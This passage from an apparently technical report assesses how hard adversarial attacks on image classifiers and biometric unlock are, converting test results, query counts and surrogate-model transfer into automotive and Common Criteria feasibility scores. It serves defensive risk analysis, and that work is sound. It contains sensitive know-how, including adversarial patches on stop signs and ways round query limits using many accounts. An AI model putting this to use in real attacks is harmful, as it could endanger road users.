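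| Specialist expertise | Whether public code worked as it was or the testers had to adapt it | Whether outsiders have the same code and skill |
| Knowledge of the item | The threat model: white-box, gray-box or black-box | How closely the supplier guards that information, and whether a surrogate could replace it |
| Window of opportunity | The query count, if the queries must go to the real product | Access to the sign, car or camera, and the risk of being noticed |
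| Equipment | The computer used for the attack | Tools for carrying out the attack physically |

**Expertise.** ENISA defines a proficient attacker as one who can follow an available procedure and adjust its parameters as a manual describes, and an expert as one who can implement a newly published attack from a paper or redesign a known attack to get around a particular countermeasure. In a robustness test, running a standard attack from a public toolbox would be proficient work (3 points in the car table), and designing an adaptive attack would be expert work (6). Few test reports state the required level directly, but a reader can usually infer it from the description of the method. If the testers later publish the code of their adaptive attack, the next attacker needs only to be proficient.

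*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews camera attacks, rates them on the car standard's five factors, and derives the knowledge factor from the assumed threat model. This is the most direct link between a test condition and a point value, but it can give too many points when the testers used the model's weights only because they had them.

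Smartcard laboratories have a procedure for almost the same problem. Developers often lend them "open samples", cards on which the evaluator can run test software or bypass some protections. An evaluator who has used one calculates the score twice. The first calculation estimates the effort of an attacker who has no open sample. The second scores the effort the evaluator needed, plus up to 9 points for the difficulty of obtaining an open sample. In most cases, the lower total is the final score. ENISA also asks whether an attacker could practise on a "sibling product", a similar card on the open market with fewer protections.

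Weights that a supplier lends to a tester are like an open sample, and a surrogate model is like a sibling product. The analyst can score two attack paths and base the rating on the one with the lower total. In the first, the attacker steals the weights, which may add 11 points for strictly confidential knowledge. In the second, the attacker trains a surrogate, which requires more time but less knowledge. To score the second path properly, the analyst needs results from a test that designed the attack on a surrogate and then tried it on the target.

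ENISA rates equipment mainly by purchase price. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialized, and anything more expensive is bespoke. A high-end graphics card counts as standard, so an attack computed on one workstation would score 0 for equipment. The laser set-up that Chakraborty and Chen describe, at around $10,000, would be near the border between standard and specialized.

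Robustness tests do not measure how long an attacker can stand at a junction with a ladder before a passer-by objects (window of opportunity), or how well a supplier protects its model files (knowledge). Together, these two factors can contribute up to 21 points, more than enough to move an attack from high to low feasibility whatever the test results are. To score them, an analyst needs a description of the vehicle and of the supplier's security.

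The factors also depend on each other. Common Criteria notes that expertise or equipment can replace time, and an attacker can often replace knowledge of the model with computing time on a surrogate. A rating that takes each factor's value from a different test could therefore describe an attack that nobody would carry out, such as one that needs both the secret weights and a month of work on a surrogate.

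### One patch, many prints

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a network misread the object it is attached to. Designing one may take skill, computing time and some knowledge of the network. The result is an image file that anyone who has it can print and stick on a sign. In smartcard terms, almost all the effort is identification, and the script is the file plus a note on size and position. Like the master key that all cards share, a successful patch file works against every car with the same network.

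ISO/SAE 21434 has a single value for elapsed time instead of such a split. Breier and Hou explain that analysts judge this value against the state of expert knowledge at the time of rating, so the rating depends on the date. In an invented example, an expert (6) needs five months (17) to design a patch for a difficult network, with restricted information (3), easy access to the sign (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 27, which gives a very low feasibility rating. Then someone posts the patch file online. A layman (0) can now print and attach the patch within a day (0), using public information (0), the same access (1) and an ordinary printer (0). The total falls to 1 and the rating rises to high, although neither the car nor the network has changed.

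In Breier and Hou's examples, the state of knowledge alone changed the points for time and expertise by up to 16. ETSI, a European standards body, also warns in its technical specification *Vulnerability Assessment extension for TVRA* (2025) that as attackers refine and distribute their methods, a product that could withstand an attacker with high attack potential at release may later withstand only one with basic potential.

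An analyst can allow for this within the car standard by rating the patch twice, once for developing it and once for repeating the attack, as Breier and Hou did with their electromagnetic pulse. The second rating matters more for a large fleet because it applies to every attacker after the first. Adding the two phases together, as ENISA does, would hide the second rating.

Repeating the attack may be harder if the patch works only on one version of the network. A supplier who replaces the network every month could then make the old patch file useless. Common Criteria has a level for this under window of opportunity. An attack that takes two weeks is not exploitable if the key changes every week. The car table has no such level, and its highest is "difficult", with 10 points. The supplier would also have to test the old patches on each new version, because a retrained network may make the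 same mistakes as the old one.

### An undefended sign classifier

This invented example is a baseline for judging defences. A supplier sells a traffic-sign classifier with no defence against adversarial inputs. An attacker wants a patch that makes it misread a stop sign. They train a surrogate model on public photographs of signs, design the patch with published code, print it and attach it to the sign.

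| Factor | Reason | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week for the surrogate, the patch and the sign | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | Proficient: the published code works with minor adjustments | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Restricted: the attacker needs the supplier's integration notes, which customers receive under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: a few minutes at a public road | 1 |
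| Equipment | Standard: a computer with a graphics card, and a colour printer | 0 |
| **Total** | **Feasibility rating: high** | **8** |

The high band ends at 13, so a defence has to add 6 points to the starting score of 8 to move the rating to medium. It has to add 12 for low and 17 for very low. Raising a single factor by one level is not enough to reach medium. Going from a week to a month, from proficient to expert, or from easy to moderate access adds 3 points. Going from restricted to confidential knowledge or from standard to specialized equipment adds 4. Any two of these steps are enough, because each adds at least 3 points.

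A defence can therefore make an attack noticeably harder without changing its rating. Common Criteria would reflect some of these improvements because it splits the car table's "high" range into "basic" (0 to 9 points) and "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13). A defence that raised the total from 8 to 12 would move the attack up one level in Common Criteria but not in a TARA.

The car table can also exaggerate a defence's effect. If the defence lengthens the work from one week to six, elapsed time scores 17 because the table has no step between one month and six months. The total becomes 24, which is low feasibility. Common Criteria has a step for up to two months, worth 7 points, which would make the total 14, only just medium. The Common Criteria methodology acknowledges that its point values are not mathematically proven, and evaluators may choose values between those in the table.

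### Why the success rate drops out

The success rate doesn't appear in the example. The total is 8 whether the published code produces a patch that works on 95% of test images or on 5%, as long as the attacker spends the same week and uses the same tools.

Rating an attack by the effort it needs is often reasonable, because an attacker who needs only one misread sign can choose where to put the adversarial patch. It also lets analysts compare the patch with attacks that do not involve a neural network, such as stealing the sign, for which a success rate on test images would be meaningless. That comparison can change over time, because, as *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* points out, an attacker whose easier options are blocked by defences may return to a method that previously seemed to take too much effort.

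There is a little evidence that specialists weigh these factors similarly. For *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), eight experts in adversarial machine learning and security completed a questionnaire on what makes an attack severe. Overall, they rated the attacker model, meaning what the attacker has to know and be able to reach, as the most important aspect, ahead of impact and success rate. The agreement score was 0.75, which the paper calls strong. However, the group was small, and the questionnaire covered general criteria, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have given the same attack the same rating.

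The objection is stronger when the attacker cannot choose or try again. Someone who wants to harm a particular person on a particular drive gets perhaps one chance, so a patch that works in 5% of scenes would probably fail. Scoring it the same as a patch that works in 95% would overstate the threat. But an attacker who wants to disrupt traffic across a city might put up 200 patches and be satisfied if 10 work.

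An analyst can handle both cases by stating in the threat scenario how reliable the attack must be, then scoring the effort needed to achieve that reliability. The 5% patch is reliable enough for the city attack, so the total stays near 8, with perhaps a few more points for the time and access that 200 signs require. The single-drive attack needs a more reliable patch, and the analyst has to estimate how much more work it would take to produce one. Robustness tests seldom provide that figure because they usually hold the attacker's effort fixed.

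## Models that treat the success rate as a probability

Effort ratings leave out the measured success rate, although it is the main result of most robustness tests. Several researchers have built models that treat this rate as the probability that an attack works and multiply it by other estimates to get a likelihood or a risk value. The arithmetic is simple, and the result changes when a defence lowers the success rate, whereas an effort score may stay the same. But these models assume that a rate averaged over test inputs is also an attacker's chance of success.

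### How FRAME calculates likelihood

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes the most detailed of these models. It ranks attacks on a machine-learning system for an owner who knows the system well but not the research on attacking it. The owner fills in a questionnaire about one attacker, such as a customer or an employee. The questions cover, for example, how easily this person could collect data similar to the training data, what feedback the model gives, and how easily they could alter its inputs. FRAME scales each answer to a number between 0 and 1, and a table prepared in advance lists which answers matter for each attack.

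FRAME first multiplies the relevant answers, called feasibility factors. If an attack depends on three factors that score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75, their product is 0.30. FRAME then multiplies this product by the ease of delivering the attack digitally, say 0.2, and separately by the ease of delivering it physically, say 0.8. The raw feasibility is 0.06 for digital delivery and 0.24 for physical delivery. An attack that depends on more factors tends to score lower, so splitting one question into two can lower a score without any change in the system.

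The second step takes the logarithm of each raw score and rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 1:

normalised feasibility = (log F − lowest log F) / (highest log F − lowest log F)

Here F is the raw score, and the lowest and highest values come from all the attacks on the list in the same mode, digital or physical. FRAME also adds a tiny constant to F because zero has no logarithm. Three attacks with raw scores of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 would get 1, 0.5 and 0.

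This makes the feasibility relative. If the owner made all three attacks ten times harder, the raw scores would fall to 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, but the normalised scores would still be 1, 0.5 and 0. The easiest attack on a system scores 1 whether the system is well protected or open. An analyst could use the ranking to decide which attack paths to examine first, but could not translate a FRAME score into "high" or "low" feasibility.

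The third step estimates the success rate from published research. Shapira and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract records of attacks from papers published since 2010 in leading journals and conferences. If some records match both the attack and the system exactly, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise it gradually relaxes the criteria and takes a weighted average in which closer matches count more. For example, with invented weights of 2 for a close group of records averaging 90% and 1 for a broader group averaging 60%, the estimate would be 80%. Shapira and colleagues list the type of model, the dataset and the attacker's knowledge among the characteristics of each record, but not the perturbation budget, so an average may mix barely visible changes with obvious ones.

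FRAME then multiplies normalised feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood for each mode, and combines the two modes:

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

Suppose an attack has a digital feasibility of 0.6 and a digital success rate of 0.9, whose product is 0.54. Its physical feasibility is 0.3 and its physical success rate is 0.4, whose product is 0.12. The overall likelihood is 1 − 0.46 × 0.88, or about 0.60. This formula is correct if the attacker tries both modes and they succeed or fail independently. If the physical attack worked only when the digital one also did, the overall likelihood would be 0.54.

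Finally, FRAME multiplies the likelihood by an impact score and by 10. The published formula for impact multiplies terms of the form 1 − severity, so a more severe impact would lower the risk. The paper's text describes the opposite, so the formula is probably missing a "1 −" in front of the product.

### What the validation covered

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems: a model that scores product reviews, a malware classifier for email, traffic steering in a mobile network, an image-quality ranker, a satellite beam controller and a product-relevance classifier. Developers and researchers who worked with each system said whether they agreed with the top-ranked attacks. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning then discussed each result together and rated its overall accuracy. The ratings averaged 9 out of 10.

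The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the specialists saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it. Asking them to rank the attacks themselves first would have been a harder test. The evaluation also involved no attacks on the six systems. FRAME ranks the attacks on a system but does not measure the system's robustness, so two models with the same questionnaire answers get the same scores even if one resists attacks far better.

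The success rates also contain errors. When the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. They regard this as confirmation that the extraction works, but the likelihood is proportional to the success rate, so a wrong rate in a record can make the result wrong too.

FRAME can also recalculate a risk after adversarial training. It multiplies the old risk score by the success rate that other papers report for the attack against adversarially trained models. For example, a score of 6.0 with a remaining success rate of 30% becomes 1.8. In the product-review system, this moved the two top-ranked evasion attacks, which had scored 5.984 and 5.593, below attacks that slow the system down or copy the model.

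This calculation overstates the defence's effect because the old score already includes the old success rate. For an attack that exists in only one mode and had an 80% success rate before training, replacing 80% with 30% would reduce the score from 6.0 to 2.25, whereas FRAME reduces it to 1.8. If training left the success rate at 80%, FRAME would still lower the score to 4.8.

### Adding detection, scenarios and attack steps

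Any perturbation budget is partly arbitrary. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) replaces the budget with a chance of detection. It defines the probability of damage as the chance that an attack succeeds times the chance that a successful attack goes unnoticed. A tester runs several attacks on each image, keeps the smallest change that works, and looks up how likely a change of that size is to go unnoticed. The estimated probability of damage is the average of these chances over all images, counting an image as zero if every attack on it failed. If the chances for four images are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the estimate is 0.375.

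Their experiment compared an ordinary classifier with three that researchers had trained for robustness, using 200 small photographs:

| Model | Success rate at a budget of 2/255 | Success rate at a budget of 8/255 | Estimated probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 16% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Rice-Overfit | 20% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Carmon-Semi | 13% | 33% | 0.33 |

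Engstrom-Robust looks safer than Rice-Overfit at the smaller budget and less safe at the larger one. An analyst who had only one of these columns could judge the wrong model to be better defended. The combined estimate doesn't require choosing a budget, but it separates these two models by only one point.

However, the last column is a relative figure, not a real probability. Klemenc and Trittenbach had no human observers, so they assumed that a detector would be about as sensitive to changes as the four models were on average. Adding a fifth model would therefore change the figures for the other four. With real observers, the method could give an absolute figure, but only for attacks in which being noticed matters. People may well notice a sticker on a road sign, for example, and do nothing about it.

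A success rate can instead be weighted by how often the situation occurs. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020) defines risk as the average damage over all the conditions a model will encounter, weighted by their likelihood. Its example is a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance of an attack on one of the street signs. If attacks succeeded 40% of the time, they would add 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 to the chance of an error.

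The weight for fog can come from weather records. No similar records exist for attacks, and the 0.1% is an illustration. When Schwerdtner and colleagues compared 20 networks, they took plain averages over sensor faults, random noise, weather and adversarial attacks, without estimating how often each occurs. The test result can also change an attack's frequency, since people may attack more often once they learn that an attack works.

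Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, go further and express the result in money. Their simulation draws repeatedly from attack likelihoods and ranges of impact to build a distribution of losses. For a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system, it gives an expected loss of about $1.6 million a year. Such a simulation can show how uncertain the losses are, but it needs the attack likelihoods as inputs, and a robustness test does not supply them.

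An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal into steps. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, use separate branches for the machine-learning part of an attack and for conventional steps, such as getting access to the model. For each attack method, they multiply the measured error rate by an assigned "frequency", which in their experiments was 0.9 for methods from a public toolbox and 0.7 for others. They assume that the attacker uses the method with the highest product, and multiply that product by the probabilities of the conventional steps. In their worked example, a method that tries many inputs has an error rate of 0.5 and a frequency of 0.9, and access to the model has a probability of 0.05, so the path has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0225.

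The assigned probabilities affect the result more than the measured error rate does. In the experiments, the probabilities of conventional steps ranged from 0.01 to 0.1, so a different judgement about a single step could change the result tenfold, while raising the error rate from 50% to 100% would only double it. The error rates are also imprecise because they come from 50 test images. An observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 64%.

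For a road-sign classifier, the tree gave an attack probability of 5.39 × 10⁻⁵. Yamaguchi and Aoki do not define this figure per drive, per year or for a given number of attackers, so it is useful only for comparisons. They also combine white-box, surrogate and query attacks in a weighted average instead of applying the easiest-path rule.

The comparisons can still be informative. On a clothing classifier, adversarial training raised the attack probability from 1.05 × 10⁻³ to 1.58 × 10⁻³. The training reduced the error rates of most surrogate attacks to zero, but one query attack became more successful, and query attacks were already the easiest way to attack the classifier. Limiting queries reduced the probability by a factor of about 37. FRAME could not have reproduced the increase, because it multiplies the old score by a success rate, which is never greater than 1.

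### Attackers choose their inputs and try again

All these models use an average over inputs the tester selected. Yamaguchi and Aoki let the attacker choose the best method but not the best image, although a real attacker may be able to choose both.

The experiment by Klemenc and Trittenbach shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the image. For each model, they also recorded the smallest change that caused an error on any of the 200 images. Even for the model with the best result, this minimum was 0.0012 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, so an attacker who could pick the image would need almost no perturbation budget. Klemenc and Trittenbach reject the minimum as a measure of robustness because it keeps shrinking as the sample grows. The objection is statistically sound, but the shrinking reflects a real advantage for an attacker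 with many images to choose from.

Retrying matters as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%, of succeeding at least once. A model like FRAME that uses 7% as the probability of success would understate this attacker's chances by a factor of almost 14.

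But attempts on a neural network are rarely independent, because a patch that fails once will keep failing until the scene changes. Here are three invented patterns that would all appear in a test report as a 7% success rate:

| How the errors are distributed | 50 attempts at one random sign | One attempt at each of 50 random signs | One attempt at the weakest sign, found in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
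| Every sign fails 7% of the time, at random | 97% | 97% | 7% |
| 10% of signs fail 70% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 97% | 70% |
| 7% of signs always fail, the rest never | 7% | 97% | 100% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker in the first row but hardly at all in the others, where finding a vulnerable sign matters more. The middle column assumes that attacks on different signs succeed or fail independently. If the patch worked only in certain evening light, attacking 50 signs at noon would count as little more than one attempt. With a 7% success rate and 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success could be anywhere from 7% to 100%, depending on how the outcomes are related.

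The attacker's chance of success also depends on how many errors the attack needs. A car's camera may take 50 pictures of a sign as the car approaches, and the software may act only if most of them agree. If each picture has an independent 7% chance of error, a wrong majority is practically impossible. If the patch causes errors in either all 50 pictures or none, the chance of a wrong majority is 7%. Correlation between errors therefore helps an attacker who needs many errors, although it hurts one who needs only a single error.

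A robustness test could supply most of the missing information if the tester attacked each scene repeatedly, with small changes in angle and light, and reported the success rate for each scene as well as the average. The analyst would then need to estimate how many attempts the attacker gets and determine whether they can choose the scene. Some published rates already include retries, because a query attack may submit hundreds of inputs before the tester counts one success. Applying the formula for repeated attempts to individual queries would then count those retries twice.

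The average success rate is a fair estimate of an attacker's chance only when the attacker gets a single attempt and cannot choose the scene, and the test images resemble the scenes that might occur. The attack on one person during one particular drive, discussed under effort ratings, comes close to meeting these conditions.

A success rate can also greatly overstate the probability of failure when disturbances are random rather than deliberate. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) tested whether successful attacks indicate a risk from random disturbances of the same size. He generated noise biased towards the direction in which an attack had changed an image. A setting called the concentration controls the strength of this bias. At zero the noise is purely random, and at very high values it amounts to the attack itself.

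A 20-step version of the PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 made ResNet-50, a common network, misclassify all 2,000 photographs. At Rossolini's reference concentration, where the noise leans only slightly towards the attack, the network misclassified about 3% of the noisy images. A simpler, single-step attack succeeded on 91% of images, but noise that leaned towards its directions caused errors 14% of the time. The noise was less likely to produce the errors that the stronger attack had found.

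The 100% is still the relevant figure for an attacker who can set every pixel exactly. It would be a mistake to use it as the probability that sensor noise causes an error in a scenario model such as Schwerdtner and colleagues'. The success rate for an attacker who cannot reproduce the pattern exactly is probably between 3% and 100%, but Rossolini's noise does not imitate printing or weather, so the 3% is not an estimate for physical attacks.

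### Fixed thresholds in biometric testing

In phone security, a measured success rate does determine an ordinal level. Phones that unlock with a face or fingerprint use a model to decide whether the input belongs to the owner. Manufacturers used to report mainly how often a random stranger's face or finger unlocks the phone. That rate ignores active attackers, so Android introduced a spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts in which a copy of the owner's face, finger or voice, such as a photograph or a moulded fingerprint, unlocks the phone (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

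The current rules, in Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, sort phones into three classes:

| Class | Spoof acceptance rate over all spoof types | Limit for level A spoofs | Limit for level B spoofs | Longest time before the phone asks for a PIN, pattern or password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strongest) | 0–7% | 7% | 20% | 72 hours |
| 2 | 7–20% | 20% | 30% | 24 hours |
| 1 | 20–30% | 30% | 40% | 24 hours |

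In every class, no single type of spoof may succeed more than 40% of the time. Classes 2 and 3 also require a secure processing path, so that an attacker who has taken over the operating system cannot feed in false data. Apps can use classes 2 and 3 for authentication, but only class 3 can release an app's cryptographic keys.

The test procedure deals with both weaknesses of an average rate. Because attackers can choose their input, testers first look for the best way to present each spoof. They tilt a photograph in steps of 10 degrees, bend it at the cheeks, change the lighting or smudge the lens, then measure the success rate only under the conditions that work best. They count a spoof only if it would pass as the real person with the anti-spoofing checks switched off, so that a poor copy doesn't make the phone look more secure than it is.

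In classes 1 and 2, the phone limits retries by requiring the PIN, pattern or password after three failed attempts. At a spoof acceptance rate of 7%, three independent attempts give the attacker a 20% chance of success, and at 20% they give a 49% chance. Only slowing the attacker down would achieve much less. Android's compatibility rules for version 9 required a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failed attempts. On its own, a 30-second pause after every five failures would delay 50 attempts by only four and a half minutes, and at 7% per attempt the attacker's chance of success would still reach 97%.

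The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that the 7% limit for the strongest class is too lax and should be closer to 1%. The measurement is also less exact than the thresholds suggest. Android recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which takes 385 attempts per person and about 32 hours for ten people. By Android's own reckoning, a phone measured at 7% could have a true rate from 2% to 12%, and a phone at 12% belongs in class 2.

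More attempts per person do not solve the problem if each person's outcomes are correlated. Suppose a spoof always works on 7% of people and never on the rest. A test with ten randomly chosen people, the minimum number, would have a 48% chance of including nobody vulnerable and therefore reporting a 0% success rate. Android asks testers to include people of different ages, genders and ethnicities partly because performance can be much worse for some groups.

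The thresholds work because the procedure fixes most other things, including what the attacker makes, from which materials, and how testers count an attempt. This means the attacker's effort varies little within each type of spoof, so the success rate can determine the level. For an effort rating, the analyst instead decides what counts as success and then asks how much effort it takes. Testers should also use the actual phone, and Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* notes that an independent third party has to do the testing.

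Even so, the class applies only to known kinds of attack. Android's face test covers copies of the owner's face but not patterns designed to fool the model without resembling anyone, the closest equivalent to an adversarial patch. Android says such attacks could work in principle and that it would revise the test if researchers showed that they did.

A standard for sign recognition could borrow parts of this procedure. It could specify a set of patches, limit the time and money for making them, and require testers to find the worst angle on a real car before measuring the success rate. The limit on attempts would be much harder to copy. A phone detects a failed spoof because the face does not match, and it can then require a PIN. A car that reads an attacked stop sign correctly usually does not detect the attack, so it cannot count failed attempts, and the attacker can move the patch and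 try again with the next car.

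## Query counts and computing time as measures of effort

Some robustness tests record the effort an attack takes, usually as a number of queries or an amount of computing time, as well as whether it succeeds. An analyst can convert these figures into days, which makes them closer to the five effort factors than a success rate is. The conversion depends on how fast the attacker can send queries, which tests seldom specify, and on which statistic the test reports.

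### How success rises with the number of queries

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, attacked a network that sorts small colour pictures into ten classes. Their attack, RIBA, tries a perturbation, records how the network's score for each class changes, and uses that record to choose the next perturbation. They ran RIBA and two attacks from 2019 on the 9,498 test pictures that the network classified correctly. The L-infinity budget was 8/255, and an attack failed if it had found no adversarial example after 10,000 queries.

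| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA (2019) | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack (2019) | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA (2026) | 100% | 107 | 50 |

The success rates are almost identical because the limit of 10,000 queries is so high. At a lower limit they would differ. RIBA's median of 50 means that the attack had succeeded on half the pictures after 50 queries, so a tester who stopped there would report a success rate of about 50% for the same attack on the same network. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its query limit. The most useful result is the whole curve of success against queries, because an analyst can read from it the rate for however many queries the attacker can make.

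If a report has no curve, the median is a better guide than the mean, but it needs some measure of spread. All three means are about twice the median. If every query had the same small chance of success, the mean would be only 1.44 times the median, so some pictures must be much harder than others. The effect of this variation depends on whether the attacker can choose the sign. Suppose half the signs take 50 queries and half take 1,000, for a mean of 525. An attacker who can use any sign can give up on each one after 50 queries and will average 100 queries per success, while one who needs a particular sign may have to make 1,000.

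Means and medians can also mislead because Krone and colleagues, as is common, calculated them only from successful attacks. On larger photographs, SimBA succeeded 84.8% of the time against the network Inception-v3, with a mean of 1,567 queries, and 80.4% of the time against another, ViT-B/16, with a mean of 1,154. But if every failed attempt used all 10,000 queries, ViT-B/16 took more queries per success despite its lower mean, about 3,590 compared with 3,360 for Inception-v3.

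### Attacks that see only the decision

An attacker who sees only the final label learns less from each query than one who sees a score, because the label doesn't show whether a small change helped until the attack works. Decision-only attacks usually start from a heavily altered picture that the model already misreads, then reduce the alteration while keeping the wrong label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe how these attacks came to need fewer queries. The early Boundary Attack moved at random along the border between two labels and was extremely inefficient. A later method, SignOpt, estimates a good direction first, but typically samples 200 directions for each step. One step then takes at least 200 queries, four times what RIBA needs for its median picture.

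Newer methods test whole blocks of pixels at once and avoid measuring the exact distance to the border every time. Liu and colleagues also use the picture to choose a better starting direction, which uses no queries. They report that their attack outperforms earlier ones, particularly when few queries are allowed, such as fewer than 100.

Query counts therefore go out of date. An analyst who still used SimBA's median from the table would overestimate the queries needed today by more than a factor of two. The counts also apply to digital changes to a single fixed image. A printed patch has to work from many angles, so developing one by trial and error would probably take more queries.

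### From queries to days

A query count becomes a time once the analyst knows the rate. The points in this table are those of the car standard's example table for elapsed time, counting only the time spent on queries:

| Queries needed | At one a second | At 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 seconds (0 points) | Half a day (0 points) |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes (0 points) | 10 days (4 points) |
| 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes (0 points) | 100 days (17 points) |
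| 10 million | 116 days (17 points) | 274 years (19 points) |

Suppose the other four factors add up to 7 points, as they did for the undefended sign classifier. An attack that needs 10,000 queries then totals 7 points (high feasibility) at one query a second and 24 points (low) at 100 queries a day. The choice of statistic can matter just as much. At 100 queries a day, SimBA's median of 1,021 queries on Inception takes 11 days, for a total of 11 points, which is still high. An analyst who used the test's limit of 10,000 queries instead would rate the same attack low.

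For a model behind a web service, the provider sets the query rate. For a car, the attacker may be able to buy a second-hand camera unit and query it on a workbench, limited only by the unit's speed. These queries are part of developing the attack, so the window of opportunity for them is unlimited. The attacker needs access to a public road only at the end. A high query count is a real obstacle only if the attacker cannot get a copy of the product or cannot read its output.

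Reducing the number of queries can require more computing. RIBA, for example, adjusts its own small networks 160 times between queries. This suits most attackers, because their own computers have no query limit.

### Limits, lockouts and suspicious queries

A rate limit makes an attack take longer, but an attacker can often get around it by working in parallel. If each account allows 100 queries a day, 10,000 queries take 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts, and the elapsed-time score drops from 17 points to 0. The analyst then has to assess how hard it is to obtain 100 accounts.

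If a lockout permanently blocks a user after 50 queries, the analyst needs the attack's success rate at 50 queries, which is still about half for RIBA on the small pictures. Unlike a phone checking passcodes, a picture classifier cannot tell which attempts have failed, so a lockout has to count all queries or pick out suspicious ones.

An attack by trial and error sends many similar pictures, so a stateful defence records earlier queries and looks for such a series. Detection could raise the effort considerably if the attacker lost an account with every alarm. However, Liu and colleagues report that one such defence, Blacklight, detected none of their attacks. The result concerns a single detector, but it is a reason not to add points for query detection until someone has tested the detector in question against current attacks.

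Some queries cost the attacker more than others. Pictures that a content filter recognises as banned, for example, might get an account closed, while harmless ones pass unnoticed. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), an earlier attack designed to avoid such "bad" queries, Stealthy HSJA, sends about 10 million queries for every 1,000 bad ones. Compare it with an invented attack that sends 10,000 queries, half of them bad. If a bad query costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the two attacks cost the same when

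5,000 + 5,000r = 9,999,000 + 1,000r

which gives r of about 2,500. Below that, the stealthy attack is the more expensive one, although it sends a fifth as many bad queries. A report that gives only the total, or only the number of bad queries, could lead an analyst to choose the wrong attack as the easier path.

### Attacks that hardly query the target

A surrogate model can make the target's query limit mostly irrelevant. The attacker sends thousands of queries to the surrogate, where nobody limits or records them, and may need only one query to the target to check the result. In the example above, 10,000 queries at 100 a day led to a low feasibility rating. If a surrogate takes a week to prepare and the attack transfers, elapsed time scores 1 point, the total is 8 and the rating is high. Under the easiest-path rule, the high rating then applies however strict the query limit is.

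Liu and colleagues note that attacks guided by a surrogate become much less effective if the surrogate has a different architecture from the target or was trained on a different kind of data, so an attacker may have to try more than one surrogate. If one surrogate in five works and each takes a week, the attacker needs five weeks on average, which scores 17 points instead of 1 and changes the rating to low. But an attacker who rents enough computers can train all five at once and finish in a week.

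A tester faces the same uncertainty and cannot remove it by testing more. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that complete coverage is infeasible. Adversarial examples occupy large connected regions of the input space, and an attack transfers where the surrogate's region overlaps the target's. They cite earlier work that found these regions can extend in about 25 independent directions, which makes overlaps likely. A complete test would have to find every overlap between the target and every surrogate an attacker might build.

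Their conclusion is convincing, but part of the formal support is weak. They cite a proof that a related problem, fitting a simple classifier to data with outliers, is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. This proof does not concern transferred attacks, and typical cases of an NP-complete problem can still be manageable. A simpler argument is enough. An attacker could train an unlimited number of different models, so no test can include them all.

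Cox and Bunzel propose testing with a deliberately varied set of surrogates instead. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment, which compares how two networks respond internally to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 when compared with one another. Cox and Bunzel recommend using at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, including one that scores about 0.55 or more against the target and one that scores about 0.35 or less. They would then use regression to estimate the risk from the results, but the paper does not try out the procedure.

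Computing the similarity score requires access to the target's internals, which a tester has but a black-box attacker does not. A tester can therefore pick a closely matched surrogate that an attacker could find only by luck or by building several. If the attack transfers only from that surrogate, the analyst should add the time an attacker would need to find a similar one. If it also transfers from dissimilar surrogates, almost any surrogate will work, and the week in the example is a fair estimate.

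### Survival analysis of attack time

An attacker with a surrogate or the model's own weights is limited mainly by computing time. Charles Meyers and co-workers at Umeå University studied how much computing time attacks take from 2023 to 2025. In a doctoral thesis collecting this work, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform under real-world attack, partly because ordinary testing finds only failures on data similar to the training data. However, the experiments used laboratory attacks on benchmark data, so they do not show how well any metric predicts attacks on products in use.

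They propose using survival analysis instead, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here, pictures take the place of patients, and a picture "dies" when the attack makes the model misclassify it. The survival function S(t) is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the attack has run for time t. A picture that is still classified correctly when the test ends counts as having lasted at least that long. This avoids the problem with SimBA's averages, which left out the pictures that lasted longest.

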